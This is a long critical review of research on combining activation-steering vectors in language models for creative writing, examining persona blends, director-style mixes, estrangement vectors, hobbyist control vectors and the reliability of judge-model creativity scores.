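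The savings are also measured mainly against the discussion, which took 513 seconds per question and would cost about $25.50 for 10,000 questions. The blend took 19 seconds and would cost $0.30. But the plain prompt would cost only $0.25, and the multi-role prompt $0.56 because its answers are nearly twice as long. The blend was also quicker than the plain prompt, which took 23.9 seconds, despite writing slightly more. Adding a vector cannot make a model generate faster, so this gap probably reflects how the runs were timed.

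### The human ratings

Eleven volunteers rated answers from the plain prompt, the discussion and the blend, using the same rubric as the judge. The blend had the highest average for both originality and elaboration on every task. Averaged over the four tasks, its originality was 3.66, compared with 3.27 for the discussion and 2.95 for the plain prompt. Its elaboration was 4.11, compared with 2.71 for the discussion and 3.41 for the plain prompt. The volunteers did not rate the multi-role prompt, which is meant to do the same job as the blend, so there is no human comparison between the two.

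It is hard to tell how reliable these averages are. The volunteers gave 132 scores in total, or 12 each, and there are 12 combinations of method and task. This suggests that each person rated each combination once, which would give 44 ratings per method and 11 per combination. But the published averages don't fit. The plain prompt scored 3.11 for originality on alternative uses, and neither 11 nor 33 whole-number ratings can average 3.11 (with 11 ratings, 34 points would give 3.09 and 35 would give 3.18). Either some volunteers gave fractional scores or the ratings were divided unevenly, and the paper does not say how many ratings each combination received.

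If there were about 11 ratings per combination, the difference between two methods would be uncertain by roughly half a point. In originality, the blend beat the plain prompt by 1.22 points on the instances task and by 0.46 to 0.60 on the other three tasks. It beat the discussion by 0.12 on the alternative uses task. These differences all favor the blend, which is some evidence that it helps, but most are too small to trust individually.

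The volunteers' ratings also provide a check on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. On the answers both scored, the rank correlation between them was 0.73 for originality, which is good for a subjective quality, and 0.43 for elaboration. They disagreed most about elaboration for the discussion, which volunteers rated between 2.33 and 3.04, while the judge gave it at least 4 on every model.

Pai and colleagues also describe their raters only as volunteers, whose approval may not predict what an editor would think. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to a prompted model's output in 82.7 per cent of quality comparisons, whereas lay readers did so in 44.0 per cent. Lay readers tended to justify their choices by how well a text flowed or how easy it was to follow.

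### Does the blend fuse two personas?

The main evidence that the blend does more than make answers creative comes from answers to a question about redesigning a hospital. Pai and colleagues steered Llama with the environmentalist vector, the creative professional vector and the blend, which is the mean of the two. The environmentalist vector produced a practical plan with community gardens, renewable energy and cycle paths. The plan contained one error, the claim that sunlight boosts vitamin B. The creative vector produced a "Bioluminous Biome" of radiant forests and crystalline geodes. The blend produced "Fractal Forests", described as short-lived gardens growing inside glass domes.

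Pai and colleagues interpret this as a fusion in which the gardens come from the environmentalist persona and the language comes from the creative professional persona. That would be useful to a writer, who could control what a text is about with one vector and how it sounds with another.

The full texts don't support this reading very well. If anything, the environmentalist's practical content is easier to find in the answer from the creative vector alone, which mentions recycled wood and sustainable ecosystems as well as forests and habitats that sprout edible flowers. The published text from the blend has an enchanted forest and some sonic flowers, but no renewable energy, recycling or waste reduction.

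A broader test points the same way. Three judge models divided 100 points among five traits for answers to a set of neutral planning questions:

| Steering | Creative | Environmental |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 14.9 |
| Creative professional only | 43.2 | 13.5 |
| Environmentalist only | 19.2 | 30.8 |
| Both, averaged | 43.9 | 12.3 |

The blend scores almost the same as the creative vector alone, and its environmental score is lower than the unsteered model's. Pai and colleagues suggest that artistic wording hid the environmental content from the judges. This is possible, and because the scores must total 100 points, a very creative answer also leaves fewer points for everything else. But the simpler explanation is that the environmentalist vector had very little effect after averaging halved it.

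For the third piece of evidence, Pai and colleagues subtracted the model's original activations from the steered ones at each layer and projected the difference onto each persona's vector.

The blend moved the activations towards both the creative professional and the environmentalist. A prompt asking for both roles moved them towards the creative professional but slightly away from the environmentalist. Pai and colleagues conclude that steering controls several personas at once more reliably than prompting.

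At layer 20, however, the result for the blend follows from how it is constructed. With a coefficient of 2.0 and two vectors, the code adds *v*₁ + *v*₂, whose projection on the first vector is |*v*₁| + *r*|*v*₂|, where *r* is the cosine between the two vectors. This is positive unless the vectors strongly oppose each other. The projections at later layers are more informative because they show that the change survives further processing. But they don't show whether a reader would notice it, and the trait scores suggest that a reader would not notice the environmentalist persona.

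### More personas, but weaker ones

Pai and colleagues also tried blends of one to seven personas on Llama. They started with the creative professional and added the environmentalist, the futurist, the futurist a second time, a social entrepreneur, an industry insider and an analytical thinker. Creativity scores stopped improving after three personas. On their project page, they conclude that blends containing the creative professional do very well and that the benefit of blending is not simply additive.

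The first lesson is weaker than it sounds because every blend tested included the creative professional. The only condition without that persona was the environmentalist alone. A blend of an environmentalist, a futurist and a social entrepreneur would show whether diverse perspectives help by themselves, but nobody knows how it would score.

The dilution described earlier complicates the second lesson. Because the overall coefficient stayed at 2.0, adding a persona also changed the strength of the others. The order of additions never varied either, so a gain at the third step could be due to the futurist in particular. The fourth step adds no new persona.

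This matters most when comparing the pair with the creative vector alone. Pai and colleagues take the pair's higher originality as a sign that the environmentalist vector contributes something. But the creative vector may have been too strong at 2.0, and if so, weakening it would raise originality no matter which vector was added.

Running the creative vector alone at half strength, a coefficient of 1.0, would distinguish between these explanations, since the pair combines the creative and environmentalist vectors at 1.0 each. The appendix doesn't include this run. If the creative vector alone scored as high as the pair, the environmentalist would have contributed nothing to originality. If it scored lower, replacing the environmentalist in the pair with a random vector of the same length would show whether the content of the second persona matters.

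The appendix does vary the overall steering coefficient. These are the originality scores at layer 20:

| Coefficient | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.53 | 4.23 | 4.40 | 4.30 | 4.63 | 4.60 | 3.53 |
| Llama | 4.47 | 4.43 | 4.50 | 4.57 | 4.53 | 4.53 | 4.80 |
| Gemma | 5.00 | 4.87 | 5.00 | 4.97 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

On these figures, originality hardly depends on the coefficient until it reaches 5, although Pai and colleagues describe 0.1 as too weak. At 0.1, the code adds a twentieth of what it adds at the default setting, yet Llama still scores 4.47, compared with 4.05 for its best score with any prompt on any task in the main experiment. Qwen scores 4.53 at 0.1 and 4.15 with its best prompt.

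I would be surprised if such a small push produced nearly the whole gain. The steered runs may have differed from the prompted ones in some other way, such as the choice of questions or the generation settings. Nearly all the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per setting. Differences of 0.1 are therefore probably noise, but a gap of 0.4 is not. The table has no run with the coefficient set to zero, which would show how the unsteered model scores under the same conditions. This omission seems more serious than the missing half-strength run, because it bears on whether steering caused the improvement at all.

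### Do judge models reward ornate wording?

GPT-4o-mini assigned all of these originality scores. Its instructions define the highest score by how unique and unexpected an idea is, with no requirement that the idea would work or even make sense. In the hospital texts, the creative vector makes Llama write about "kaleidoscopes of possibilities" and "molecular cuisine", and the judge could give high marks to an ordinary garden described in such language.

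GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and it also filtered the answers used to extract the vectors. The creative vector therefore leans towards what GPT-4o-mini rates as creative, and any bias the model has in favour of a certain kind of prose would affect both the vector and the scores.

Pai and colleagues partly answer this worry by testing the prompt at a high temperature. This made the wording more varied but raised originality only slightly, and on alternative uses Qwen scored 4.15 with the high-temperature prompt and 4.71 with the blend. So the judge does not reward random variety, but it may still reward ornate prose, a recognisable style that a higher temperature would not produce.

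Length is a less likely explanation for the scores, because the blend beat the multi-role prompt with much shorter answers. The blend's answers averaged 476 tokens, compared with 861 for the multi-role prompt and 407 for the plain prompt.

Recent work gives reason to doubt judge models' creativity scores. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters found the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. An open-weight judge model gave every machine-written story a perfect 5 for creativity and for originality, similar to the near-perfect scores Gemma received. On the stories by people, the judge's scores for surprise were unrelated to the human scores.

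The two sets of scores also seem to measure different things. The human raters' creativity scores correlated mainly with novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's correlated most closely with elaboration, which is easier to see on the surface of a text.

The wording of the question can matter even more, at least for small judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) showed 7-billion-parameter models a short story beside the same words in random order. Every judge preferred the real story at least 88 per cent of the time when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, the judges trained as assistants did no better than chance, and one picked the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think this judge took "creative" to mean "unusual". GPT-4o-mini is a stronger model and had a detailed rubric, so it would probably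 not fail so badly, but a rubric that defines originality by rarity could encourage the same mistake.

Two studies, however, give some support to using models as judges. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) weakened one feature of literary passages at a time (vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure) and had a model rate the results. The ratings depended mainly on sentence structure and less on vocabulary, which would support BILLY's results if it also held for lists of ideas. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), the odds that experts preferred a passage rose by a factor of 1.88 for each unit of difference in a judge model's novelty scores.

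The choice of judge also matters. *LitBench* (2025) found that the strongest general-purpose judges rate creative writing nearly as well as models trained for the task. But in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 general-purpose judges agreed with human preferences between two pieces of writing an average of 53.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and there is little reason to think it is among the strongest judges.

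The judge may well have rewarded style, but no one has shown that it did. The volunteers also preferred the blend, though ornate prose could have impressed them too. This would be easy to test directly. A model could rewrite the blend's answers in plain language without changing the ideas, and the judge could score them again. If the advantage disappeared, the vector would have changed the prose and not the ideas. Fiction writers might still find that useful, but the originality score is not supposed to measure it.

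### When prompts match or override vectors

BILLY's prompts had little effect. In the test that divided 100 points among five traits, a prompt naming three roles left the creative score at 18.9 and lowered the environmental score from 14.9 to 14.2. This is surprising because the vectors come from prompted answers in which the role was clearly visible, so prompting for one role must have worked on the extraction questions.

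The weakness may lie in this particular multi-role prompt. It describes the creative professional as a specialist in aesthetics, narrative and emotion, while the prompts used to build the creative vector call for "novel ideas and unconventional solutions", which is much closer to the originality rubric's criteria. The fairest comparison would use one of those prompts directly. Pai and colleagues did not test this, so part of the blend's lead could come from better instructions rather than from steering.

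Bas and Novak found prompts much harder to beat. In their study, vectors matched prompts only on some kinds of behaviour. Steering towards a profession could work badly, and steering towards a doctor scored tens of points below a prompt. Steered answers also averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompted answers. The steered average includes some very strong steering, but BILLY doesn't score relevance or coherence separately, so a similar drop in either would be hard to see in its results.

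This may help explain why, in BILLY, the creative professional vector used alone raised its trait by 24 points, while the environmentalist vector used alone raised its own by 16. "Creative professional" names a job, but its prompts describe a disposition towards novelty, which is the kind of target that steering works well for. The environmentalist persona needs particular knowledge and concerns.

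Prompts can also cancel a vector's effect completely. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) studied the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology, in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger, to score each character on every trait. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions in character, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the scores for each trait.

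In a test of the extraversion vector, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them outgoing and half reserved. It chose the outgoing statements when steered toward extraversion and the reserved ones when steered away from it. But when the prompt also described an extroverted character, the vector had no visible effect at any strength that left the output readable, and the model kept answering as an extrovert even when steered the other way.

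This result is discouraging for fiction, because story prompts usually describe the characters. If a sentence about a cheerful lighthouse keeper can override a vector for gloom, the vector is useful only where the prompt leaves the mood open. Frising and Balcells also saw little change when the steered model answered open-ended questions, though they judged this by reading the outputs and did not score them.

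But much of the contrast with BILLY could come from their method. They added the vector at every layer but only at the last token of the input, whereas BILLY keeps adding it as the model generates the answer. Steering once, before the answer begins, can be enough to decide a choice between ten statements, but its effect can fade over several paragraphs. It remains unclear whether steering at every token could override a description of a character, and BILLY's scores don't show that it would, because BILLY never tested a vector against a prompt that contradicted it.

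### Listing uses for a mug is not writing a story

Each of BILLY's four tasks requires five separate ideas, and one strange idea doesn't make the other four worse. None of the tasks requires a character, a scene or an ending. In a story, each sentence has to fit what came before, so a method that makes ideas more surprising could easily make the plot worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they made a 7-billion-parameter model write less predictable stories. Some of the stories contradicted themselves, and human readers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs.

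The tasks may not even measure creativity. They reward divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. Tutone and colleagues point out that no one has proved that this ability tracks creativity in people, let alone in language models. A model that finds odd uses for a mug may help someone looking for a premise, but the premise is a small part of creative work.

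The longer hospital answers give some idea of what the same steering might do to narrative prose. The creative vector produced "Curvaceous curves" and a "Narrative Narrative Network", and the blend produced a "Nexus Nexus" and "Gravity-defying gravitational waves". Readers can easily skip over these slips in a list of proposals, but they would meet one every few lines in a short story.

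## What happens when two contrasting storytelling styles are mixed?

Researchers have rarely tested combined vectors on fiction. Sahoo and Shenk mixed vectors for two film directors with opposite moral outlooks. *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement* (Vechtomova, French and colleagues, 2026) combined a vector for literary prose with one for impossible events.

The first study reports that one director's style dominates the other's and that mixing keeps the text coherent, but neither claim is well supported. More fundamentally, the arithmetic of the mix suggests that averaging two opposed styles removes what makes them different. The second study avoids this problem by combining vectors that change different things. Its results are more promising, but the study is small.

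### Spielberg, Scorsese and one prompt

Sahoo and Shenk presented their study at a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. For each director, they took 20 passages from each of five films, including *E.T.* and *Jurassic Park* for Spielberg and *Goodfellas* and *Taxi Driver* for Scorsese. They used only redemptive sequences from *Schindler's List*, so the Spielberg vector represents hopeful passages from his films more than his style as a whole. The text came from screenplays, plot synopses and film analysis, so both vectors may also reflect how people write about films.

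The model wrote 50 scenes of up to 200 tokens for each of the five mixes at each of four coefficients from 0.5 to 2.0. All 1,000 scenes answered the same prompt, which asked for a short cinematic scene in which a character faces a moral choice. The study lists no run with the coefficient at zero, so we don't know how the unsteered model would have scored, which makes most of the results hard to interpret.

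Two classifiers scored the scenes. One rated moral tone from -1 (dark, like the Scorsese passages) to +1 (hopeful, like the Spielberg passages), after training on a dataset of moral judgements and on passages from the two directors. The other gave the probability that a scene was in Spielberg's style rather than Scorsese's. Sahoo and Shenk measured coherence by perplexity, treating lower values as more coherent. They also measured the number of words and sentences, the share of text inside quotation marks and vocabulary variety.

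### An equal mix cancels the contrast

Let *u*₁ be the Spielberg vector and *u*₂ the Scorsese vector, each scaled to length 1. Half their sum is the part they share, and half their difference is the part that separates them:

*s* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂) / 2 and *d* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / 2

The Spielberg vector is then *s* + *d*, and the Scorsese vector is *s* − *d*. If Scorsese's share of the mix is *t*, the mix is

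(1 − *t*)*u*₁ + *t* *u*₂ = *s* + (1 − 2*t*)*d*

The shared part is the same in every mix, and only the contrast changes. It goes from full strength towards Spielberg to zero at *t* = 0.5, then to full strength towards Scorsese.

Because the two vectors have equal length, *s* and *d* are at right angles and their squared lengths add up. Sahoo and Shenk measured a cosine of 0.29 at layer 28, so the squared length of *s* is (1 + 0.29) / 2 = 0.645 and that of *d* is (1 − 0.29) / 2 = 0.355, which gives lengths of 0.80 and 0.60. The table lists these figures beside the second classifier's results at a coefficient of 1.0.

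| Scorsese's share | Length of the mix | Shared part | Contrast | Probability of Spielberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 towards Spielberg | about 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.30 towards Spielberg | about 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none | about 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.30 towards Scorsese | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 towards Scorsese | 0.49 |

The proposition mentioned earlier, that the even mix is the shortest, rests on a formula for the second column, with *r* for the cosine:

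squared length = 1 − 2*t*(1 − *t*)(1 − *r*)

The proposition is correct but omits what the equal mix consists of. The contrast between hope and despair cancels, so the mix pushes the model towards whatever both sets of film passages have and the neutral passages lack, which might be heightened emotion or the phrasing of a synopsis. The contrast cancels whatever the cosine is, so this also holds at the other 18 steered layers, where the cosine may differ.

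An equal mix will therefore not, by itself, give a writer a scene with both Spielberg's hope and Scorsese's dread. Later layers could still respond unevenly to the part the two vectors share, and the prompt could supply the moral conflict.

### Did mixing keep the text coherent?

Steering the model towards a single director produced the highest perplexity at coefficients of 1.5 and above, reaching about 28 for Spielberg and 20 for Scorsese. When Scorsese made up a quarter or half of the mix, perplexity was only 8 to 9, even at a coefficient of 2.0. Sahoo and Shenk call this a "coherence valley" and attribute it to the mixed vectors being shorter.

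Vector length probably explains some of the difference in coherence. At a coefficient of 2.0, the code adds a vector of length 2.0 for a single director but only 1.61 for the equal mix, and a shorter vector should disrupt the text less. Direction must matter too, because vectors of the same length had different effects. Perplexity peaked at 28 for one single director and 20 for the other, and of the mixes with one quarter and three quarters Scorsese, Sahoo and Shenk name only the first as staying coherent.

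A better test is to compare the equal mix at a coefficient of 2.0 with a single director at 1.5. The mix is then the longer vector, at 1.61 against 1.50, so it should have the higher perplexity if length were the whole explanation. The peaks of 28 and 20 occur somewhere at or above 1.5, but the paper's text doesn't give their coefficients. If either director's perplexity was already above 9 at 1.5, length cannot explain the difference. If both were still below 9, nearly all the rise in perplexity happened between 1.5 and 2.0, and length could explain most of the difference. In an appendix, Sahoo and Shenk assume a steep, exponential rise like this, but they don't test it.

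A perplexity of 8 or 9 also probably doesn't mean that the scenes made sense. Repetitive text has low perplexity, because after the model has written the same phrase three times, the fourth is easy to predict. The sentence lengths suggest that something like this happened. In the mixes that were one-quarter and one-half Scorsese, sentences averaged 280 to 305 tokens at coefficients of 1.5 and above, although each scene was supposed to stop at 200.

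The two counts may use different tokens. The program that measured sentences counts words and punctuation marks, while a model's tokens are often fragments of words. For ordinary prose, the program's count should therefore be lower than the model's, though a long run of punctuation could make it higher. Unless that happened, either the limit or the measurement was wrong. If the figures are even roughly right, these scenes had almost no sentence breaks. Sahoo and Shenk call the values pathological.

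The moral scores also suggest that the text had broken down. At a coefficient of 1.5, every mix scored about 0 with a variance below 0.001, so 50 scenes about moral choices typically differed by only about 0.03 on a scale from -1 to 1. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that steering this strong destroyed the meaning of the text. Their conclusion is convincing, but it applies to the mixes as much as to the single directors. The advantage in perplexity appears only at strengths where none of the text seems to have been usable.

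"Composing persona vectors for creative generation in language models" nevertheless recommends mixing opposed vectors whenever strong steering is needed, because a mix is said to be more coherent than a single vector "at equivalent total magnitude". The proposition cannot support this, because it shows that the magnitudes are not equivalent. The equal mix would need a coefficient of 1.87 to match a single director at 1.5. If two vectors are exactly opposite, their equal mix has a length of zero, so the text stays coherent only because the model isn't being steered.

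Two other style results may also be due to how they were measured. The program found almost no dialogue in these "cinematic" scenes, but it looked for quotation marks, which screenplays don't put around speech. Vocabulary was most varied when the mix was three quarters Scorsese, but scenes in that mix got shorter as the coefficient rose, and a shorter text tends to repeat fewer words.

### The moral tone of the scenes

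At a coefficient of 1.0, the average moral score was lowest, at about -0.38, when Scorsese made up a quarter of the mix. Scorsese alone scored about 0. If the vectors had blended smoothly, the score would have fallen steadily as Scorsese's share rose. Sahoo and Shenk attribute the dip to interference. They think a little Scorsese is enough to bring in dark material but not enough to organise the scene around it.

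The published spread suggests there may have been no dip. For Spielberg alone, the band of one standard deviation either side of the average runs from -1.0 to 0.25. Its midpoint is about -0.38, the same as the score for the mix. If the chart cuts the band off at -1.0, the bottom of the scale, the true average is even lower. So scenes written with the hopeful Spielberg vector alone were already about as dark as any in the experiment, and adding Scorsese seems to have made little difference at first, then raised the score.

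This score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a scene about a moral choice would score -0.6 without steering, the Spielberg vector made it more hopeful, but if it would score 0.3, the vector made it less hopeful, contrary to what its name suggests.

Sahoo and Shenk also scored positive and negative moral content separately, from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over all four coefficients. Scenes from the mix with one quarter Scorsese scored about 0.60 for positive content and 0.40 for negative, while scenes from Spielberg alone scored near 0 on both. They conclude that a small amount of the opposing style makes a story morally richer, and they suggest using it to create narrative tension.

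The averages don't show this, though it would be useful to writers if it were true. The averages would be the same if 60 per cent of the scenes were entirely hopeful and 40 per cent entirely dark, with no tension in any of them. The separate scores also conflict with the overall score. For Scorsese alone, the positive score averaged about 0 and the negative score 1.0, so the scenes must have been almost entirely negative at every coefficient. Yet the overall score for the same scenes was about 0 at coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5. These results can't both be right if the overall score is the balance between positive and negative content.

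### Did Spielberg overpower Scorsese?

As the table shows, the second classifier labelled nearly everything as Spielberg until the mix contained no Spielberg, and even then it gave no clear result. Sahoo and Shenk call this "directional dominance". They suggest that the training data contains more optimistic stories than dark ones, and that later training to be helpful strengthens the tendency.

A classifier with only two labels has to score every text, even one that resembles neither director. This one learned from about 60 passages, 30 per cent of the total, which differ in subject as well as tone. Scorsese's are about gangsters and boxers, while Spielberg's are about aliens, dinosaurs and soldiers. The classifier might therefore label a scene as Spielberg just because it has no gangsters in it. In an equal mix, its score stayed at about 1.0 even at a coefficient of 2.0, when the text had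 probably become incoherent, which suggests that it chose Spielberg by default.

If unsteered scenes also score about 1.0, the Spielberg vector had no visible effect, which is almost the opposite of dominance. The Scorsese vector on its own would have cut the probability in half, the largest change in the experiment. The arithmetic of the mix fits this reading. At equal shares, the contrast between the directors cancels out, so the scene keeps the label it would have had without steering. At three quarters Scorsese, only half of the contrast is present, and the probability falls slightly.

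Sahoo and Shenk also cite the geometry of the vectors as evidence of Spielberg's dominance. They report that the mix is equally similar to both directors when Scorsese's share is about 0.4, with a cosine of 0.77 to each. But if both vectors have length 1, the mix can be equally similar to them only at a share of 0.5, where the contrast is zero and both cosines are 0.80. At 0.4, the mix has a cosine of 0.88 with Spielberg and 0.71 with Scorsese. Equal similarity at 0.4 would also count against Spielberg's dominance, because the mix would become more like Scorsese at a smaller share.

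They argue from the classifier's results that steering a model towards undesirable content takes much larger magnitudes than steering it towards benign content, which would make such attacks harder. But they didn't measure the magnitude needed in either direction, and one of their own experiments suggests the opposite.

That experiment tested each director's vector by injecting it at one layer at a time with a coefficient of 1.0. Both vectors had their strongest effect at layer 28, where the Scorsese vector lowered the moral score by 0.50 and the Spielberg vector raised it by 0.47. The dark Scorsese vector was therefore at least as effective as the hopeful Spielberg vector at the same magnitude. These shifts are probably somewhat overstated because they are the largest from 19 layers, and the baseline score is not reported. Still, this is the study's best evidence about moral tone, since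 each vector moved the scenes in the intended direction.

The single-layer result also suggests a better way to repeat the main experiment. Researchers could scale the same mixes to equal length, inject them at layer 28 only, and compare the resulting scenes with unsteered ones. Readers could then judge whether a mixed scene contains both moral outlooks or neither.

### Combining vectors that do different jobs

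Vechtomova and colleagues wanted prose with the strangeness of films by Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch, in which something impossible happens in an ordinary setting and nobody explains it. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with two vectors. The first came from 60 pairs of passages. Each pair described the same situation, once plainly and once in strange, literary prose. The second came from pairs of literary passages that differed only in whether something impossible happened, such as the contents of a dead person's letter changing. They made two versions of the second vector, one modelled on Lynch and one on Tarkovsky's *Solaris*.

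Both sides of the second set are equally literary, so the subtraction should remove literary style from the second vector. That vector therefore controls what happens in the story, while the first mainly controls how the story is told. The vectors aren't opposites, so adding them doesn't cancel the quality either is meant to contribute.

The code added the first vector at layer 13 and the second at layer 14. Both vectors had length 1, so each one's coefficient is the magnitude at which it was applied. Vechtomova and colleagues faded the steering to zero over the first 200 tokens of each 400-token passage, because constant steering made the text decay into repetition. Sahoo and Shenk applied their vectors at full strength throughout, and at 19 layers, which may be one reason their scenes broke down.

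Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the passages from 1 to 5 on estrangement (how strange a text makes ordinary experience seem) and coherence (how logical and readable it is). GPT-4o rescored all 204 passages and ranked them similarly, with correlations of 0.77 for estrangement and 0.68 for coherence.

| Steering | Estrangement | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Literary vector at 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.2 to 1.6 | about 4.0 to 4.6 |
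| Literary vector at 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Literary vector at 8.0 | 3.5 | about 2.7 |
| Literary vector at 6.0, impossible events at 3.0 to 4.5 | mostly 2.0 to 3.3 | mostly above 2.7 |

The vector for impossible events was of little use on its own. Below a coefficient of 6.0, the stories looked like unsteered ones, and above 8.0 they collapsed into repetition. But when it was added to the literary vector, a coefficient of 3.0 was enough to make the stories stranger. This is an interaction as defined earlier, because the joint effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

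With the vectors combined, the model also wrote grammatical sentences that contradict one another, a pattern that appears in neither set of training passages. In a story about public transport, it wrote, "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now."

Vechtomova and colleagues argue that combining the two vectors produces text that is strange yet coherent in a way that a single vector cannot achieve. The scores support this less firmly than the examples do. If the two vectors are orthogonal, coefficients of 6.0 and 4.5 give a combined vector of length 7.5. The literary vector alone at 7.5 scored 2.5 for estrangement and 3.8 for coherence, which is within the range reported for the combination. Some of the gain may therefore come from steering strongly enough to pass a threshold, which any sufficiently strong vector would do. Replacing the second vector with a random one of the same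 length would show how much of the gain depends on its content.

The change in the prose suggests that the added vector's content matters. The literary vector alone produced metaphors and formal diction, whereas the combination produced plainer sentences, such as "They said the cliff was not there." Scores for literary language fell as estrangement rose. A writer who wanted impossible events as well as ornate prose would have to accept somewhat plainer prose.

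Six readers, two of them practising artists, rated 16 stories without knowing how each had been made. They gave the combination 3.75 out of 5 for strangeness, compared with 2.04 for the literary vector alone and 1.42 for unsteered stories. Coherence averaged at least 4.25 in every condition. There was only one story for each prompt and condition, so the choice of stories could have strongly affected these results. Some other published examples are much harder to follow, and at a coefficient of 5.0 for the second vector, one passage broke down into "The sound of the sound of the sound".

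Stories written under instructions to be fragmented or experimental were nearly as strange as the steered ones, scoring 3.46 for strangeness. In direct comparisons, readers chose the steered story as the stranger one 16 times out of 24, a result at least that high being expected by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Their comments show a clearer difference. They found the prompted stories strange because of their punctuation and layout, and the steered stories because of what happened in them. But none of the prompts asked for complete sentences that calmly contradict each other, so it is unclear whether the model needed steering to write them.

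Vechtomova and colleagues found the same overall pattern in Mistral 7B, at lower coefficients. They intended the passages, which at 400 tokens are only about a page long, as raw material for artists rather than finished stories. Neither their study nor the one on film directors gave separate vectors to two characters in the same scene, so neither tested whether steering could keep two voices apart in a dialogue.

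### Advice from people who make vectors for fiction

Hobbyists have been combining vectors for fiction since at least 2024, and usually call them "control vectors". *Creative writing control vectors v3.0*, by the developer jukofyork, offers ready-made vectors for dozens of open-weight models, some with more than 100 billion parameters. Each vector belongs to an axis with two ends, such as simple and ornate language, or narration and dialogue.

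jukofyork warns users not to apply both ends of an axis at once, because they cancel out. In this collection the two ends are exact opposites, so ornate language at a scale of -0.5 is the same as simple language at 0.5. An equal mix therefore leaves nothing, not even the shared part that remains when two directors are mixed. For a pair of true opposites, choosing a mix is just a roundabout way of choosing one coefficient.

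Vectors from different axes can be used together, but too many at full strength may damage the output. For *n* vectors with equal weights, jukofyork suggests a maximum weight between 1/*n* and √(1/*n*) for each, depending on how correlated they are. By the earlier formula for the length of an average, the sum is as long as a single vector at a weight of 1/*n* if all the vectors point the same way, and at √(1/*n*) if they are unrelated. For two vectors, the limit is between 0.5 and 0.71. By the same reasoning, the two directors' vectors could each have had a weight of 0.62 without their sum exceeding the length of a single vector.

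The collection also includes a "de-bias" vector for every axis, which users must apply first. This moves the model's writing to roughly the midpoint between what it produces when prompted towards each end of the axis. In a discussion of the release, *A very quick test using wizard-lm-2:8x22b and temperature = 0*, the maker explains that the same scale used to have very different effects on different models, because some, such as Command R+, write darkly by default, while others, such as WizardLM-2, write positively. This is another reason to doubt that Spielberg's vector overpowered Scorsese's, since a dark vector will seem weaker on a model that is optimistic by default than it might on another model.

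The published vectors are the ones that worked. When softwareweaver, in *Question from Reddit*, asked whether a control vector could forbid complex sentences and dependent clauses, the reply was that a vector can change only one concept at a time and that many experimental vectors had failed. In the more recent *Kimi K2.6 control vectors*, gghfez postponed the empathy-to-sociopathy and compassion-to-sadism axes after failed tests. Optimism and nihilism worked as separate vectors in the published samples. Asked for a short story about a cat, the model wrote about a kitten adopted by a widower with the optimism vector, and about an indifferent museum cat with the nihilism vector. gghfez gives the same warning about using both ends of an axis together, and none of the sample stories combines two axes.

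The maker's test on WizardLM-2 combined several vectors, but with only one story per vector setting. The prompt asked for a fantasy story set on the edge of a great desert. Without vectors, the heroine makes the desert bloom and the story ends in praise of hope. With all eight de-bias vectors, a noblewoman sets out to rescue her cursed brother, and the ending doesn't reveal whether she succeeds. Adding the dialogue vector produced much more conversation, as intended. But in that story, three travellers pass every test and get what they came for, so some of the optimism that the other eight had removed may have come back.

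## How much of each trait survives when several are steered at once?

A single story can't show whether a ninth vector weakened the other eight. Two studies from 2026 tested combinations on a larger scale. Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zeng, Emami and Choi steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In both studies, traits usually weakened when combined. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors, the methods they compared preserved roughly half to three quarters of the score a trait reached alone. Zeng and colleagues found that both traits stayed strong in only 64 pairs.

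The cause of these losses is harder to establish. Steering towards one trait may work against the other. But scores would also be low if each vector was too weak for its trait to show, or if the two combined were so strong that the text became incoherent. Changing the vectors' coefficients can fix the last two problems, but not a real conflict between traits.

Neither study tested models on fiction. Subbiah and colleagues had the models answer general questions and write emails and summaries. Zeng and colleagues asked for opinions, advice and short messages, such as advice for someone who tripped in public and got straight back up.

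### Thirty-six writing preferences

The preferences that Subbiah and colleagues steered come from PLUME, a benchmark that tests whether a model can infer what a person likes from samples of their writing. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which simulates four email writers and five summary writers, each with four preferences. Some preferences are for a tone, such as blatant sarcasm or intense emotion. Others are for imagery, alliteration or archaic words, or for a whole form, such as rhyme, a screenplay or a children's book.

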